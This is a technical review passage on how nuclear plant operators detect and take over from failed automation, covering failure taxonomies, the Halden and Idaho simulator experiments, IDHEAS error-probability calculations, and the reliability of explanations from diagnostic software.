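Halden's current experiments may make such numbers easier to reach. Skraaning describes a compact laboratory where operators work individually with a single simulated reactor, and researchers study systemic automation failures and ways to help operators handle them.

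## How operators detect that automation has failed

To notice that something is wrong, operators need an expectation of how the plant should behave, a display of how it is behaving, and a reason to compare the two. They must then work out whether a mismatch comes from the plant, a sensor or the automation. Hidden automation can interfere with each of these steps.

### From expectation to cause

To notice the leak in the earlier example, where a controller tops up a leaking tank, an operator needs some idea of how much make-up water the tank normally takes. Operators who have filled the tank by hand will have this, but those who have only supervised the controller may know the target level without knowing how far open the valve should be. Even an accurate reading of the valve would then mean little to them.

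The display is the next obstacle to detection. A controller keeps one quantity steady by varying another, so a leak that would otherwise lower the tank level raises the make-up flow instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank normally takes 2 litres per second, the valve can supply 10, and the leak grows by 1 litre per second every hour. After one hour the flow has risen by half, from 2 to 3 litres per second. The level stays on target for eight hours, until the valve is fully open, then starts to fall towards the low-level alarm. Operators who watch only the level see no sign of the leak until the controller has no capacity left.

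Even when the display shows the flow, an operator has to be free to make the comparison. If the valve moves all day in response to ordinary changes, a slow trend is easy to dismiss. In the Halden tests with six small reactors, the two-person crews missed an abnormal power rise for minutes, and Arigi and Eitrheim found that monitoring in larger crews sometimes got worse when the person doing it also had to check a colleague's actions.

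After operators notice the rising flow, they still have to explain it. It could mean a leak, a faulty flow meter, or a controller that is opening the valve for no reason. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* that operators see any loss of automatic support as a failure of the automation, even if the cause is a sensor that engineers might not count as part of the automation. If there were a leak, a crew that blamed the controller and closed the valve by hand would make the level fall.

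A single fault can also produce too many signs. When several automatic functions use the same sensor, one wrong reading can set off a string of seemingly unrelated alarms, as it did on the 737 MAX. Van Paassen and colleagues describe tracing the cause as more like debugging, for pilots, than finding the right page in a manual. Automation that combines readings from several sensors can prevent this, but its actions are harder to understand.

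### Four kinds of failure

Researchers must define automation failure before they can measure how often operators miss it. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that their field has left the term vague, and that definitions that are too narrow or too broad weaken its models of human performance. They propose three categories of problems that automation creates for people, and a separate one for human and organisational slips and misconceptions. The control-room examples below are hypothetical.

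| Category | What goes wrong | Control-room example | What operators would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation's own hardware, program, logic or power supply fails | A feedwater controller loses power and its valve stops moving | A fault alarm, or a water level that drifts from its target |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation may work as designed, but the whole system goes wrong | A level controller makes up for a leak | A normal level and no alarm |
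| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | The automation misleads operators, hides what they need to know or blocks a necessary action | A start-up program pauses without showing what it is waiting for | A start-up that has stopped for no visible reason |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up, understand or manage the automation wrongly | An operator enters a target level of 40 per cent instead of 50 | A level that holds steady at the wrong value |

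This scheme counts opacity as a failure even if every component works. Skraaning lists any design that unsuitably hides the automation's responsibilities, goals, inner workings or activities from operators as a breakdown of interaction. The categories can also combine. The leak is a systemic failure, but whether the crew catches it may depend on a display that belongs in the interaction category.

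### Failures without an alarm

Systemic failures are hard to detect because the automation itself may have no fault to signal. Designers can give a controller a self-test for a lost power supply or a frozen processor, but a controller that is compensating for a leak would pass that test because it is working.

One automatic system can mask another's failure. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam after its automatic throttle wrongly switched to the mode used just before touchdown and reduced engine power. Van Paassen and colleagues recount that the autopilot meanwhile kept the aircraft on its vertical flight path until it stalled. Before the stall, a pilot who checked only the path would have seen nothing wrong.

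Automation can also operate outside the conditions it was built for without signalling this. A controller can detect that the plant has left those conditions only if its designers foresaw the situation and provided a measurement for it. Designers can do this more easily for what van Paassen and colleagues call a closed system, such as a lift, which interacts little with the outside world, than for an open system such as road traffic, where more situations can arise than anyone could list. An interlock on a single valve is close to a closed system. Automation that runs a whole start-up is more open, because a fault almost anywhere in the plant could be relevant to what it does. Operators then have to judge for themselves whether its actions still make sense.

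Accidents show that crews can miss systemic failures, but not how much more often they miss these than elementary ones. An experiment in which an automatic aid stops working would not measure this difference either, because it tests only elementary failures, which are easier to detect.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The journal published fifteen commentaries on the paper. In one of them, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) asks who decides that a design is "overly complex" or that information is "unsuitably" hidden. An operator may not know the automation because of poor training or because the interface made it impossible to learn on the job. HRA analysts face the same choice between blaming opacity and blaming training when they select weights in IDHEAS-ECA.

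Chiou would let one failure carry several labels, so that the people responsible for design, training and operation would have to address it together. This would suit engineers testing a new control room, but would be less convenient for a database of error rates, where the same event might appear under two headings. Chiou also worries that the term "automation failure" will lead investigators to blame the technology and "human performance challenges" will lead them to blame the operators, while the organisation that knew about the problem may escape attention.

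Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to classify failures by how they arise. They adapt a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into practised skills, the application of rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Their four classes are basic faults in equipment or data, designs that do not fit the situation or the user's goals, poor coordination with people, and complex interplay among several systems. These classes do not match Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. For example, a drifting level sensor is a basic fault in Van Paassen's scheme but a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's. The label "basic" is more helpful to a designer, since the remedy may be a second sensor. An analyst estimating whether operators will detect the failure is better served by "systemic", which is a reminder that the controller will go on working normally with a false reading.

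*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it performs as designed but still contributes to an accident. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, had already blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. Operators looking at a rising make-up flow have no use for a taxonomy of failures, but experimenters need one because a display that reveals a dead controller might not reveal a leak.

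In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wants to widen the study of human response to automation failures to include systems of several people and several machines. This suits a control room, where one operator may see the make-up flow rising while another sees water collecting in a drain, and neither may consider it important until they talk.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens coined the term "lumberjack effect" for the finding that automation works well most of the time but makes catastrophic errors more likely in unusual situations. Skraaning and Jamieson criticised the idea after failing to find the effect in their own study, but Endsley (2024) replies that the study does not support their criticism. If the effect is real, an HRA analyst might need to assume a higher chance of missed failures for automation that has an excellent record.

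### Halden's experiments with single operators

HAMMSAT, a satellite of HAMMLAB, is Halden's compact laboratory for single operators. Skraaning described it in October 2024 as a place to study systemic failures and test interventions against them. Operators use the displays and automation that came with its small-reactor simulator.

In Skraaning's example scenario, a process failure affects the plant while the automation continues to work towards its usual goals, which hides the failure. Automatic systems also work against each other, and none can detect its own limits. The test is demanding, but it combines so many problems that it could be hard to tell which ones an operator had missed. Running the same process failure with and without the automation that hides it would be more useful for estimating error.

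Skraaning does not name the interventions, and no results seem to be public as of December 2026. Such results would be useful to regulators. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), published by the Swedish nuclear safety authority (SSM), notes that people often cite greater automation as a reason small reactors need fewer operators, but that no reliable operating experience yet supports this.

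Testing operators individually produces more independent results, because three operators tested separately provide three results and a crew of three provides only one. But an operator working alone has no colleague to catch an oversight, and the error rates in IDHEAS-ECA assume that somebody is checking. HAMMSAT would therefore probably overstate how often a crew misses a failure. The ratio of miss rates between two conditions, such as hidden and visible failures, might apply to crews better than the rates themselves.

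Operators may also miss a failure because they don't yet know what the plant normally does. The licensed operators in Arigi and Eitrheim's tests came from conventional plants, and none had experience with the simulated type of reactor, which has its steam generator and pressuriser inside the reactor vessel. HAMMSAT could have the same problem if it recruits similar operators. Arigi and Eitrheim asked participants to think aloud, and doing the same in HAMMSAT could help researchers distinguish operators who never noticed a change from those who noticed it but attributed it to the wrong cause.

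### Where IDHEAS counts a missed failure

The NRC describes detection as beginning when operators form a mental model of the information they are looking for, before they choose where to look. Operators who don't know how a controller can fail are therefore at a disadvantage from the first stage of detection. However, in the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, hidden failure modes raise the estimated error probability only for understanding, not for detection.

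The information factor leaves the same gap because the NRC does not apply it to detection. If a faulty sensor shows a normal level and the operator reads it correctly, the NRC counts detection as successful, and the misleading reading raises the probability of a failure in understanding. This is sensible for readings that operators look at, but it does not cover a second reading, such as the make-up flow, that they never check because the first one looked normal.

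Of the remaining factors, task complexity is the best one to account for the difficulty of detecting failed automation. Its base probabilities are 0.05 when cues are not obvious and 0.1 when there is no cue. The procedures factor can also account for this difficulty, with a weight of 20 for detection if the procedure has no instruction to verify key parameters.

Suppose operators no longer have to read the make-up flow every hour. The table shows how each choice would affect Pc, the cognitive part of the error probability, if the analyst keeps 0.01 for understanding and the minimum values for decision-making and action execution.

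| How the analyst treats the missing cue | Probability of failing to detect the leak | Pc |
|---|---|---|
| No problem with detection | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| The procedure does not require a check | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Cues are not obvious | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| No cue or mental model | 0.1 | 0.11 |

An analyst who attributed the problem only to the procedure would get a probability of missing the leak 25 times lower than the 0.05 given by the entry for cues that are not obvious. Selecting both would multiply 0.05 by the procedure's factor of 20 and give 1, so the crew would be certain to miss the leak. The NRC's rule against double counting favours using 0.05 alone, because that entry already covers missing instructions.

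The complexity entries therefore fill much of the gap, as long as the analyst thinks to use them. But they describe the cue rather than the automation, so they do not account for a steady level that leads operators to believe all is well. The value of 0.1 may also be too low for some hidden failures, since people missed between 18 and 67 per cent of automation failures in the experiments behind IDHEAS-DATA. Those people were not reactor crews with colleagues checking their work, so the rates are a reason to try higher values in a sensitivity analysis, but not to replace the 0.1.

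The probability of missing a cue and the time available for the action also need to refer to the same cue. The NRC counts the time available from when operators acknowledge the cue. Suppose the supply of make-up water for the growing leak will last ten hours. The rising flow is hard to notice, but a crew that spots it after an hour has nine hours left. The low-level alarm is easy to notice but leaves less than two hours. The analyst can use either cue, but combining the alarm's low probability of being missed with the nine hours would make the crew look far too reliable, and combining the 0.05 for the rising flow with the two hours could penalise the crew twice for the same delay.

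These entries also determine how much a better display can lower the probability. If operators could see that the controller was compensating, they would have a mental model to guide their search, and an analyst might justify 0.05 instead of 0.1. An alarm that compared the water entering the tank with the water leaving it could remove the complexity entry and lower the probability to 0.0001. But designers can add such an alarm only for failures they have foreseen, so operators would still have to search for the others.

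## Taking over from automation after being out of the loop

Operators who notice that automation has failed must do its work themselves. After a period of supervising, they may be out of the loop, meaning that they have lost track of the process the automation controls. They then lack what they would have known from running the plant by hand, such as which way the readings were moving and what they last did about it. They have to catch up before they can act safely, while conditions in the plant keep changing.

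### How supervision weakens a takeover

People look at a process less often when reliable automation controls it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, adds that they remember less of what happened, because people remember their own actions better than actions they have only watched, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who has opened a feedwater valve by hand in five small steps will probably remember that the steam generator needed more and more water, while one who watched an automatic controller do the same may have to work it out from a graph.

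Manual skill also fades, but over months or years. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who routinely fly with automated systems and fully trust their own control of the aircraft only when all of those systems are working. Regular simulator practice can restore skill and confidence. Memory and monitoring need a different remedy, such as a display of recent history, because operators can't learn from practice what the plant has been doing for the past hour.

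The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when they need to. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. More reliable automation gives operators fewer reasons to monitor the system and fewer chances to practise.

More reliable automation can still make a plant safer despite the conundrum. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a controller fails once a year and the crew mishandles 1 per cent of takeovers. That gives 0.01 mishandled takeovers a year. A better controller fails once in ten years, but its crew is out of practice and mishandles 5 per cent, which gives 0.005 a year. The better controller halves the rate of mishandled takeovers, but an analyst who left the HEP at 1 per cent would have claimed a tenfold reduction.

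### Takeover with and without a request

In a takeover on request, the automation stops and alerts the crew. The procedure automation in the 2009 Halden study worked this way, pausing when it met a problem.

Automation that cannot detect its own failure does not issue a takeover request. For example, a feedwater controller with a drifting sensor keeps adjusting its valve as usual. The operators have to notice the problem, conclude that the controller is wrong and override it. Until they do, the controller may undo their corrections. The 737 MAX pilots faced this when MCAS kept pushing the nose down after they had raised it.

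Automation can disconnect when it reaches its design limits, and SKYbrary warns that crews may get too little information about such a failure or its effects. How quickly operators must take over depends partly on what the plant is doing. A paused start-up can often wait, but if a feedwater controller disconnects at full power, the water level may start to change immediately.

A clear takeover request makes it easy for the crew to detect the problem and gives the HRA analyst a definite point from which to time the response. The crew can still misunderstand the situation or run out of time. Without a request, the crew loses time before it starts to respond. It can also fail to detect the problem, or detect it and decide to leave the automation in charge.

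### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Wickens's lumberjack effect is that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works but worsens them when it fails. The degree is higher when automation does more of a task, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating them as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

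| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern fits the prediction. It is stronger for performance than for awareness or workload, where the averages barely reach or narrowly miss the usual significance threshold. The experiments come from several fields, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern.

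Onnasch and colleagues found a much steeper decline when automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They advise designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if a failed takeover would be serious. The advice is sensible, but the tau is fragile because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had helped to run both.

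A tau also shows how consistently performance falls, not how far, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether a higher degree of automation makes a failed takeover 10 per cent more likely or ten times more likely. In the breakdowns covered by the meta-analysis, the automation stopped completely and people had to resume the task. This is a fair model of a controller losing power, but a poor model of one that keeps running on a false reading.

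Wickens describes an experiment that comes closer to a silent failure. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly during practice and for six trials. On the seventh, the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot gave the best results while the line was right and the worst when it was wrong. The guidance line alone had also helped in the earlier trials, but when it failed, it was nearly as safe as manual control.

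The main weakness of this literature is its reliance on student participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Those four show little sign of a pattern. Only one, which used air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and its tau was zero.

### What happened with nuclear operators

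Jamieson and Skraaning went back to four older Halden studies to see whether the effect appeared in realistic nuclear work. They presented all four in the slides on "apostasy" in automation modelling and later published the strongest in full.

The oldest study, from 1998, used six simulator scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classed as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these classifications by counting and timing the actions of the interlocks, controllers and other devices in each scenario. Almost any scenario could come out as high or low, depending on the formula. The original researchers had also deliberately varied the tasks along with the automation, so the study could not isolate the effect of either.

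In 2002, researchers tested three degrees of procedure automation on a French simulator. Participants worked more efficiently with more automation during normal operation (p < 0.014), but the degree of automation made no difference to awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The statistics imply only six participants, who worked alone, were mostly engineers, and did not have to use the automated procedures. A table in the slides that describe the study lists them as licensed operators, which makes the result look more relevant to a control room than it is.

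The 2009 study tested whether highly automated operation put crews out of the loop. The researchers looked for cases where awareness and performance both dropped, and a process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. Transparency varied in this study too, but Jamieson and Skraaning do not break down the 17 cases by display. Doing so might have shown whether a transparent display kept crews in the loop.

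The strongest test is another HAMMLAB experiment from 2002, reported in detail in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Eight licensed crews each worked with four degrees of procedure automation, from manual upwards. They began with a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves open and close in turn. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the automation could not continue to the next step. The crew was supposed to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

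The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the awareness scores relevant to the comparison.

### The argument over the Halden result

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the failure in this experiment was in a valve rather than in the automation. Automation that helps a crew through a procedure might well help it manage a broken valve, so the result would be weak evidence about what happens when the automation itself is wrong. Endsley, who otherwise agrees with Wickens, disagrees here because many real automation failures start with a fault in the underlying equipment.

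Both have a point, and distinguishing the two kinds of takeover helps show where each applies. The automation stopped at the stuck valve, so the crews got something close to a request to take over. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that more procedure automation does not greatly harm a licensed crew's performance in a requested takeover. It does not show what the same crews would have done if the automation had carried on as though the valve had closed.

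The awareness result is harder to defend. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain process readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the measure partly to avoid interrupting the crews, which is an advantage in a full-scope simulator, but the measure tests judgment about the scenario more than knowledge of the plant's state at the moment of takeover.

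Operators' own ratings, however, showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and this effect was statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or dislike of it.

Eight crews is also a small sample for showing that something has no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and reanalysed the data with two more scenarios added. The effects on response time and task performance were still not significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, though that figure depends on the effect size they assumed. The repetition of the failure is a problem that is harder to resolve. Every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four of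 its scenarios, and according to Wickens, automation failures do the most harm the first time, when nobody expects them. The comparison of automation levels averages each crew's first encounter with three repeats.

Jamieson and Skraaning disagree with the engineer David Kaber about whether levels of automation are a useful concept. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) wants researchers to describe how people respond at each level, to give designers more detailed frameworks. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Jamieson and Skraaning say that the necessary data do not exist and probably never will, and that adding detail will not fix a concept that predicts badly. They mention several airlines that wrote policies around a simple scale of automation levels and then dropped them, because pilots switch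 the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that do not fit such a scale.

Kaber's programme would give HRA analysts the kind of data they need, if anyone could carry it out. For now, IDHEAS-ECA has no weight for the degree of automation, and the evidence does not support inventing one. A plant can have a fully automatic feedwater system and a manual start-up procedure, so it is better for an analyst to ask what the crew must take over in a particular scenario than to rate the degree of automation of the whole control room.

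### Idaho's experiment with injected faults

In *Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Joe and colleagues (2013) at Idaho National Laboratory, working on the design of small reactors, also asked how operators could stay aware of a nearly autonomous plant and remain able to regain manual control. The laboratory then ran two experiments. The first, with 101 psychology students who had about an hour each, found no difference between the two middle levels of automation it was meant to compare.

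*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes the second. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, each spent ten hours on a simulated chemical plant. They had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and a water temperature, within limits. To qualify for the scored trials, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown.

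Each participant used four levels of automation. In manual mode they did everything. In intermediate mode the software suggested an action and carried it out if they agreed. In adaptable mode they could hand over whole sections of the plant, and in automatic mode the software ran everything unless they stepped in. Twice in every 20-minute trial a pump began to lose flow or its automatic control failed. The table shows for how many seconds of a one-minute period, on average, at least one quantity was out of range.

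| Level of automation | Before a planned change in production | After the change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

This is a clear example of the lumberjack pattern. Automation kept the plant steadier in normal running, but the ranking of the modes reversed completely after a fault. Safety shutdowns after a fault were about twice as common in automatic mode as in manual mode (0.13 against 0.06 per fault), but one participant had 23 of them, roughly half the total, so this comparison is much weaker evidence.

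Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that awareness was poorer with more automation, but their scores give little support for this. When the simulation froze and participants were asked what had happened in the last three minutes, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode. When they were asked which quantities were out of range at that moment, they scored lowest in manual mode, with 6.83 out of 7 against about 6.95 in the other modes. That question was easier in the automated modes because usually nothing was out of range. Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests, and because nearly everyone scored close to full marks, the questions could hardly have detected a difference.

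So the slower recovery may have had other causes. In automatic mode, a participant had to switch the faulty pump to manual before adjusting it, while someone already in manual mode could adjust it at once. This step could account for some of the extra 11 seconds. An HRA analyst would still count those seconds, but reducing them would require a better switch rather than a better explanation of the automation.

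With practice, the time out of range after a fault, averaged over all levels, fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Participants also expected faults, since one came about every ten minutes. A reactor crew might go years without losing a given controller, so the experiment may well understate how badly a first failure would affect them. But reactor crews train for far longer and work together. Given these differences, analysts should not use the ratio of 16.7 to 5.8 as a weight for a control room.

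### What a transparent display could do for a takeover

A display can give operators some of the information they would remember if they had done the work themselves, although it cannot restore skills they have lost. With procedure automation, for example, it might list the steps completed, the step that failed and the equipment that now needs a manual command. Operators could then spend less time working out what has happened before they act.

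Designers can also replace some silent failures with takeover requests. In the earlier example of a leaking tank, the low-level alarm leaves the crew less than two hours of water. An alert when the valve reaches 80 per cent of its capacity would come after six hours and leave four hours of water. The controller would only have to show that the valve was nearing its limit, without diagnosing the leak.

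Most of the studies in this dispute did not test the effect of transparency. All four modes in the Idaho experiment displayed the same information about the process. The HAMMLAB experiment with the stuck valve varied the automation but not its transparency. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that display quality explained the differences between their 18 experiments, but they had too few experiments to rule it out. Endsley suggests that a transparent display may be why the Halden crews did not perform worse with more automation. This is possible, but it remains a guess until someone runs the same scenario with a poorer display.

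The most direct test comes from Trapsilawati's air traffic control research, which is also the basis for the IDHEAS weight of 2. Wickens combines two of these experiments, with 48 participants, all with some air traffic control experience. Software advised them how to keep aircraft apart and was right every time until, without warning, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft towards another. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes. The display helped only slightly while the advice was good, but it greatly reduced the damage from the first bad advice. Participants who had it also knew more about the traffic.

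Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch" because the display reduced the effects of the failure without losing the benefits of automation. The result is encouraging for nuclear plants, even if some of the benefit came from seeing the altitudes. But the controllers were still directing the traffic and only had to reject advice, which is easier than taking over a process that a machine has been running for hours. The 2009 Halden study did involve automation of that sort, and its transparent displays brought no clear benefit.

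### What three minutes can do to an error probability

In the IDHEAS calculation, time spent catching up contributes to Pt, the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. In an invented example, a controller fails and the crew must take over and stabilise the plant before a protection system shuts down the reactor. The time available is normally distributed with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A crew already in the loop needs 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

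If the two times are independent, the margin between them is also normally distributed. Its mean is 20 − 12 = 8 minutes, and its standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 minutes. The crew fails if the margin is below zero. Zero is 8 ÷ 3.6 = 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the crew fails about 1.3 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the crew has been supervising the automation and needs three more minutes to regain awareness of the situation. The mean margin shrinks to 5 minutes, 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and Pt rises to 8.3 per cent. The average crew still finishes in time, and the increase comes from the slower crews, which had little margin to begin with.

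| Situation | Pt |
|---|---|
| The crew is already in the loop | 1.3% |
| It needs 1.5 minutes to catch up | 3.6% |
| It needs 3 minutes to catch up | 8.3% |
| It needs 3 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 | 14% |
| It takes 3 minutes to notice the failure and 3 more to catch up | 29% |

The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third, because some operators will see the problem at a glance and others will follow a wrong idea for several minutes. The last row is a takeover without a request. The NRC starts timing when the crew acknowledges the cue, so the analyst would subtract the three minutes before the crew notices from the time available and add the three minutes of catch-up time to the time required.

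If Pc, the cognitive part of the calculation, is 2 per cent, the three minutes of catching up raise the whole HEP from 3.3 to 10 per cent. The weight for opaque automation might at most double Pc, which on its own would raise the HEP only to 5.3 per cent. When time is short, an analyst who accounts for transparency only through the transparency factor could therefore miss most of its effect. With 40 minutes available instead of 20, the same delay would make almost no difference.

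A display that halved the catching-up time would lower the HEP from 10 to 5.5 per cent. To claim that credit, a plant would need timed takeovers with and without the display, by crews that had been supervising the automation beforehand. Whether to add catching-up time also depends on where the 12 minutes came from. If it came from simulator sessions in which crews ran the plant by hand until the fault, it leaves out the catching up, and the analyst should add it. If those crews had already spent an hour watching the automation, the 12 minutes includes the delay, and adding three more would count it twice.

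## What explanations do to the people who receive automated advice

An advisory system leaves the crew at the controls, and the crew has to decide whether to follow its advice. An explanation is information about the reasons for the advice, presented with it to help the crew decide. Its usefulness depends partly on whether it describes what the software actually did.

### Two ways to explain a diagnosis

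Suppose that the plant with the leaking tank installs software that reads the instruments and suggests what is wrong. The details here are made up. Engineers could give the software three rules:

- If the make-up flow is above 3 litres per second and water is collecting in the drain, there is a leak.
- If the flow is above 3 litres per second and the drain is dry, the flow meter is faulty.
- Otherwise, everything is normal.

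This model is readable by design because its rules are the whole calculation, whether an engineer wrote them or an algorithm learned them from past plant data. An operator who knows the drain sensor is stuck on "dry" can work out that the software will misclassify a real leak as a faulty meter.

A neural network might instead combine 40 readings using thousands of learned numbers. It might recognise more faults than the three rules do, but nobody can follow its calculation, so engineers add a second program to explain each result afterwards.

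One common method is feature importance, which gives each reading a share of the result. A widely used version called SHAP divides the difference between the network's current output and its average output among the readings. If the average leak probability is 0.10 and the current output is 0.90, the display might show +0.50 for the make-up flow, +0.20 for the valve position and +0.10 for the drain level.

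Another method uses a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A program called LIME builds a surrogate around a single case by slightly changing the current readings many times, recording how the network's output changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. The operator might then see that each extra 0.1 litres per second of make-up flow adds about three percentage points to the leak probability.

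### How a convincing explanation can mislead

Suppose the network gives a leak probability of 1 when the flow is high and the drain is filling, and 0 in every other case. SHAP works out the share of each reading by averaging over the orders in which the two could be added. Adding the high flow first changes nothing, because the output stays at 0. Adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. Its share is therefore:

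½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The drain's share is also 0.5, so the display shows two equal bars, which are correct by SHAP's definition. An operator who then learns that the drain sensor is faulty might think the high flow alone still makes a leak 50 per cent likely, but without the drain signal, the network's output would be 0.

The main concern with surrogates is fidelity, which is how closely the simple model reproduces the complicated one. Even a surrogate with high fidelity may not help operators understand the network's errors. If the network is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a surrogate that gives the same diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases could match all of the network's correct diagnoses and none of its errors, so operators would learn only how the network reaches correct diagnoses.

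A language model can also write a fluent paragraph of reasons for a diagnosis. Operators may find this paragraph easier to read than a bar chart, but its fluency is not evidence that the reasons match the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes how the model reached its diagnosis, not the actual state of the plant. If the flow meter sticks at a high value, the model may wrongly diagnose a leak, and the explanation may correctly give the high reading as the reason. The three readable rules have the same weakness. To catch the faulty reading, the crew needs a second meter or someone to look at the pipe.

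### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Suppose software gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the 90 correct suggestions and reject 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so they make 86 good decisions. With explanations, they accept 88 of the correct suggestions but reject only 3 of the wrong ones, so they make 91 good decisions. Explanations improve overall accuracy here, even though operators follow seven wrong suggestions instead of four.

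Researchers call accepting correct advice a hit and rejecting wrong advice a correct rejection. They need to report the two separately because any useful software is usually right, so a single accuracy score mostly reflects how people respond to correct advice. Their response to wrong advice matters more to an HRA analyst who is modelling a crew's failure to override the automation.

### What the reviews found

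Eight of the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues based their displays on the SAT model, which sorts information into levels covering what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the results of tests published by 2020. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes did not follow the order of the levels. Effects on workload were mostly weak, while effects on trust were sometimes clear and sometimes limited to certain blocks of trials. Situation awareness improved slightly in one experiment and did not improve in another.

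Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call the model validated. Part of the problem is that researchers put the same information at different levels, and they have continued to do so since that report. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) treated the details of how a decision aid calculated its scores as part of what level 3 adds. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) assigned such details to level 2 in a very similar display. Researchers can't test what adding a level does until they agree on what each level contains.

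A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens is more favourable to transparency in general. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports the meta-analysis's results as standardised effect sizes, where an effect of 1 is roughly a difference of one standard deviation.

| Effect of more transparency on | Routine tasks | Recovery after the automation failed |
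|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |

Transparency reduced errors in both situations, but the reduction was less than half as large after a failure. Dependence on automation rose most after a failure, when people should usually depend on it less. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in errors, unless the two averages came from different experiments. The meta-analysis also combined several kinds of transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm, so its averages may not apply to any one of them.

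Rajabiyazdi, who has worked with Skraaning and Jamieson on transparency, combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. The two meta-analyses may differ because they used different studies and measures, and neither average measures how often people rejected wrong advice.

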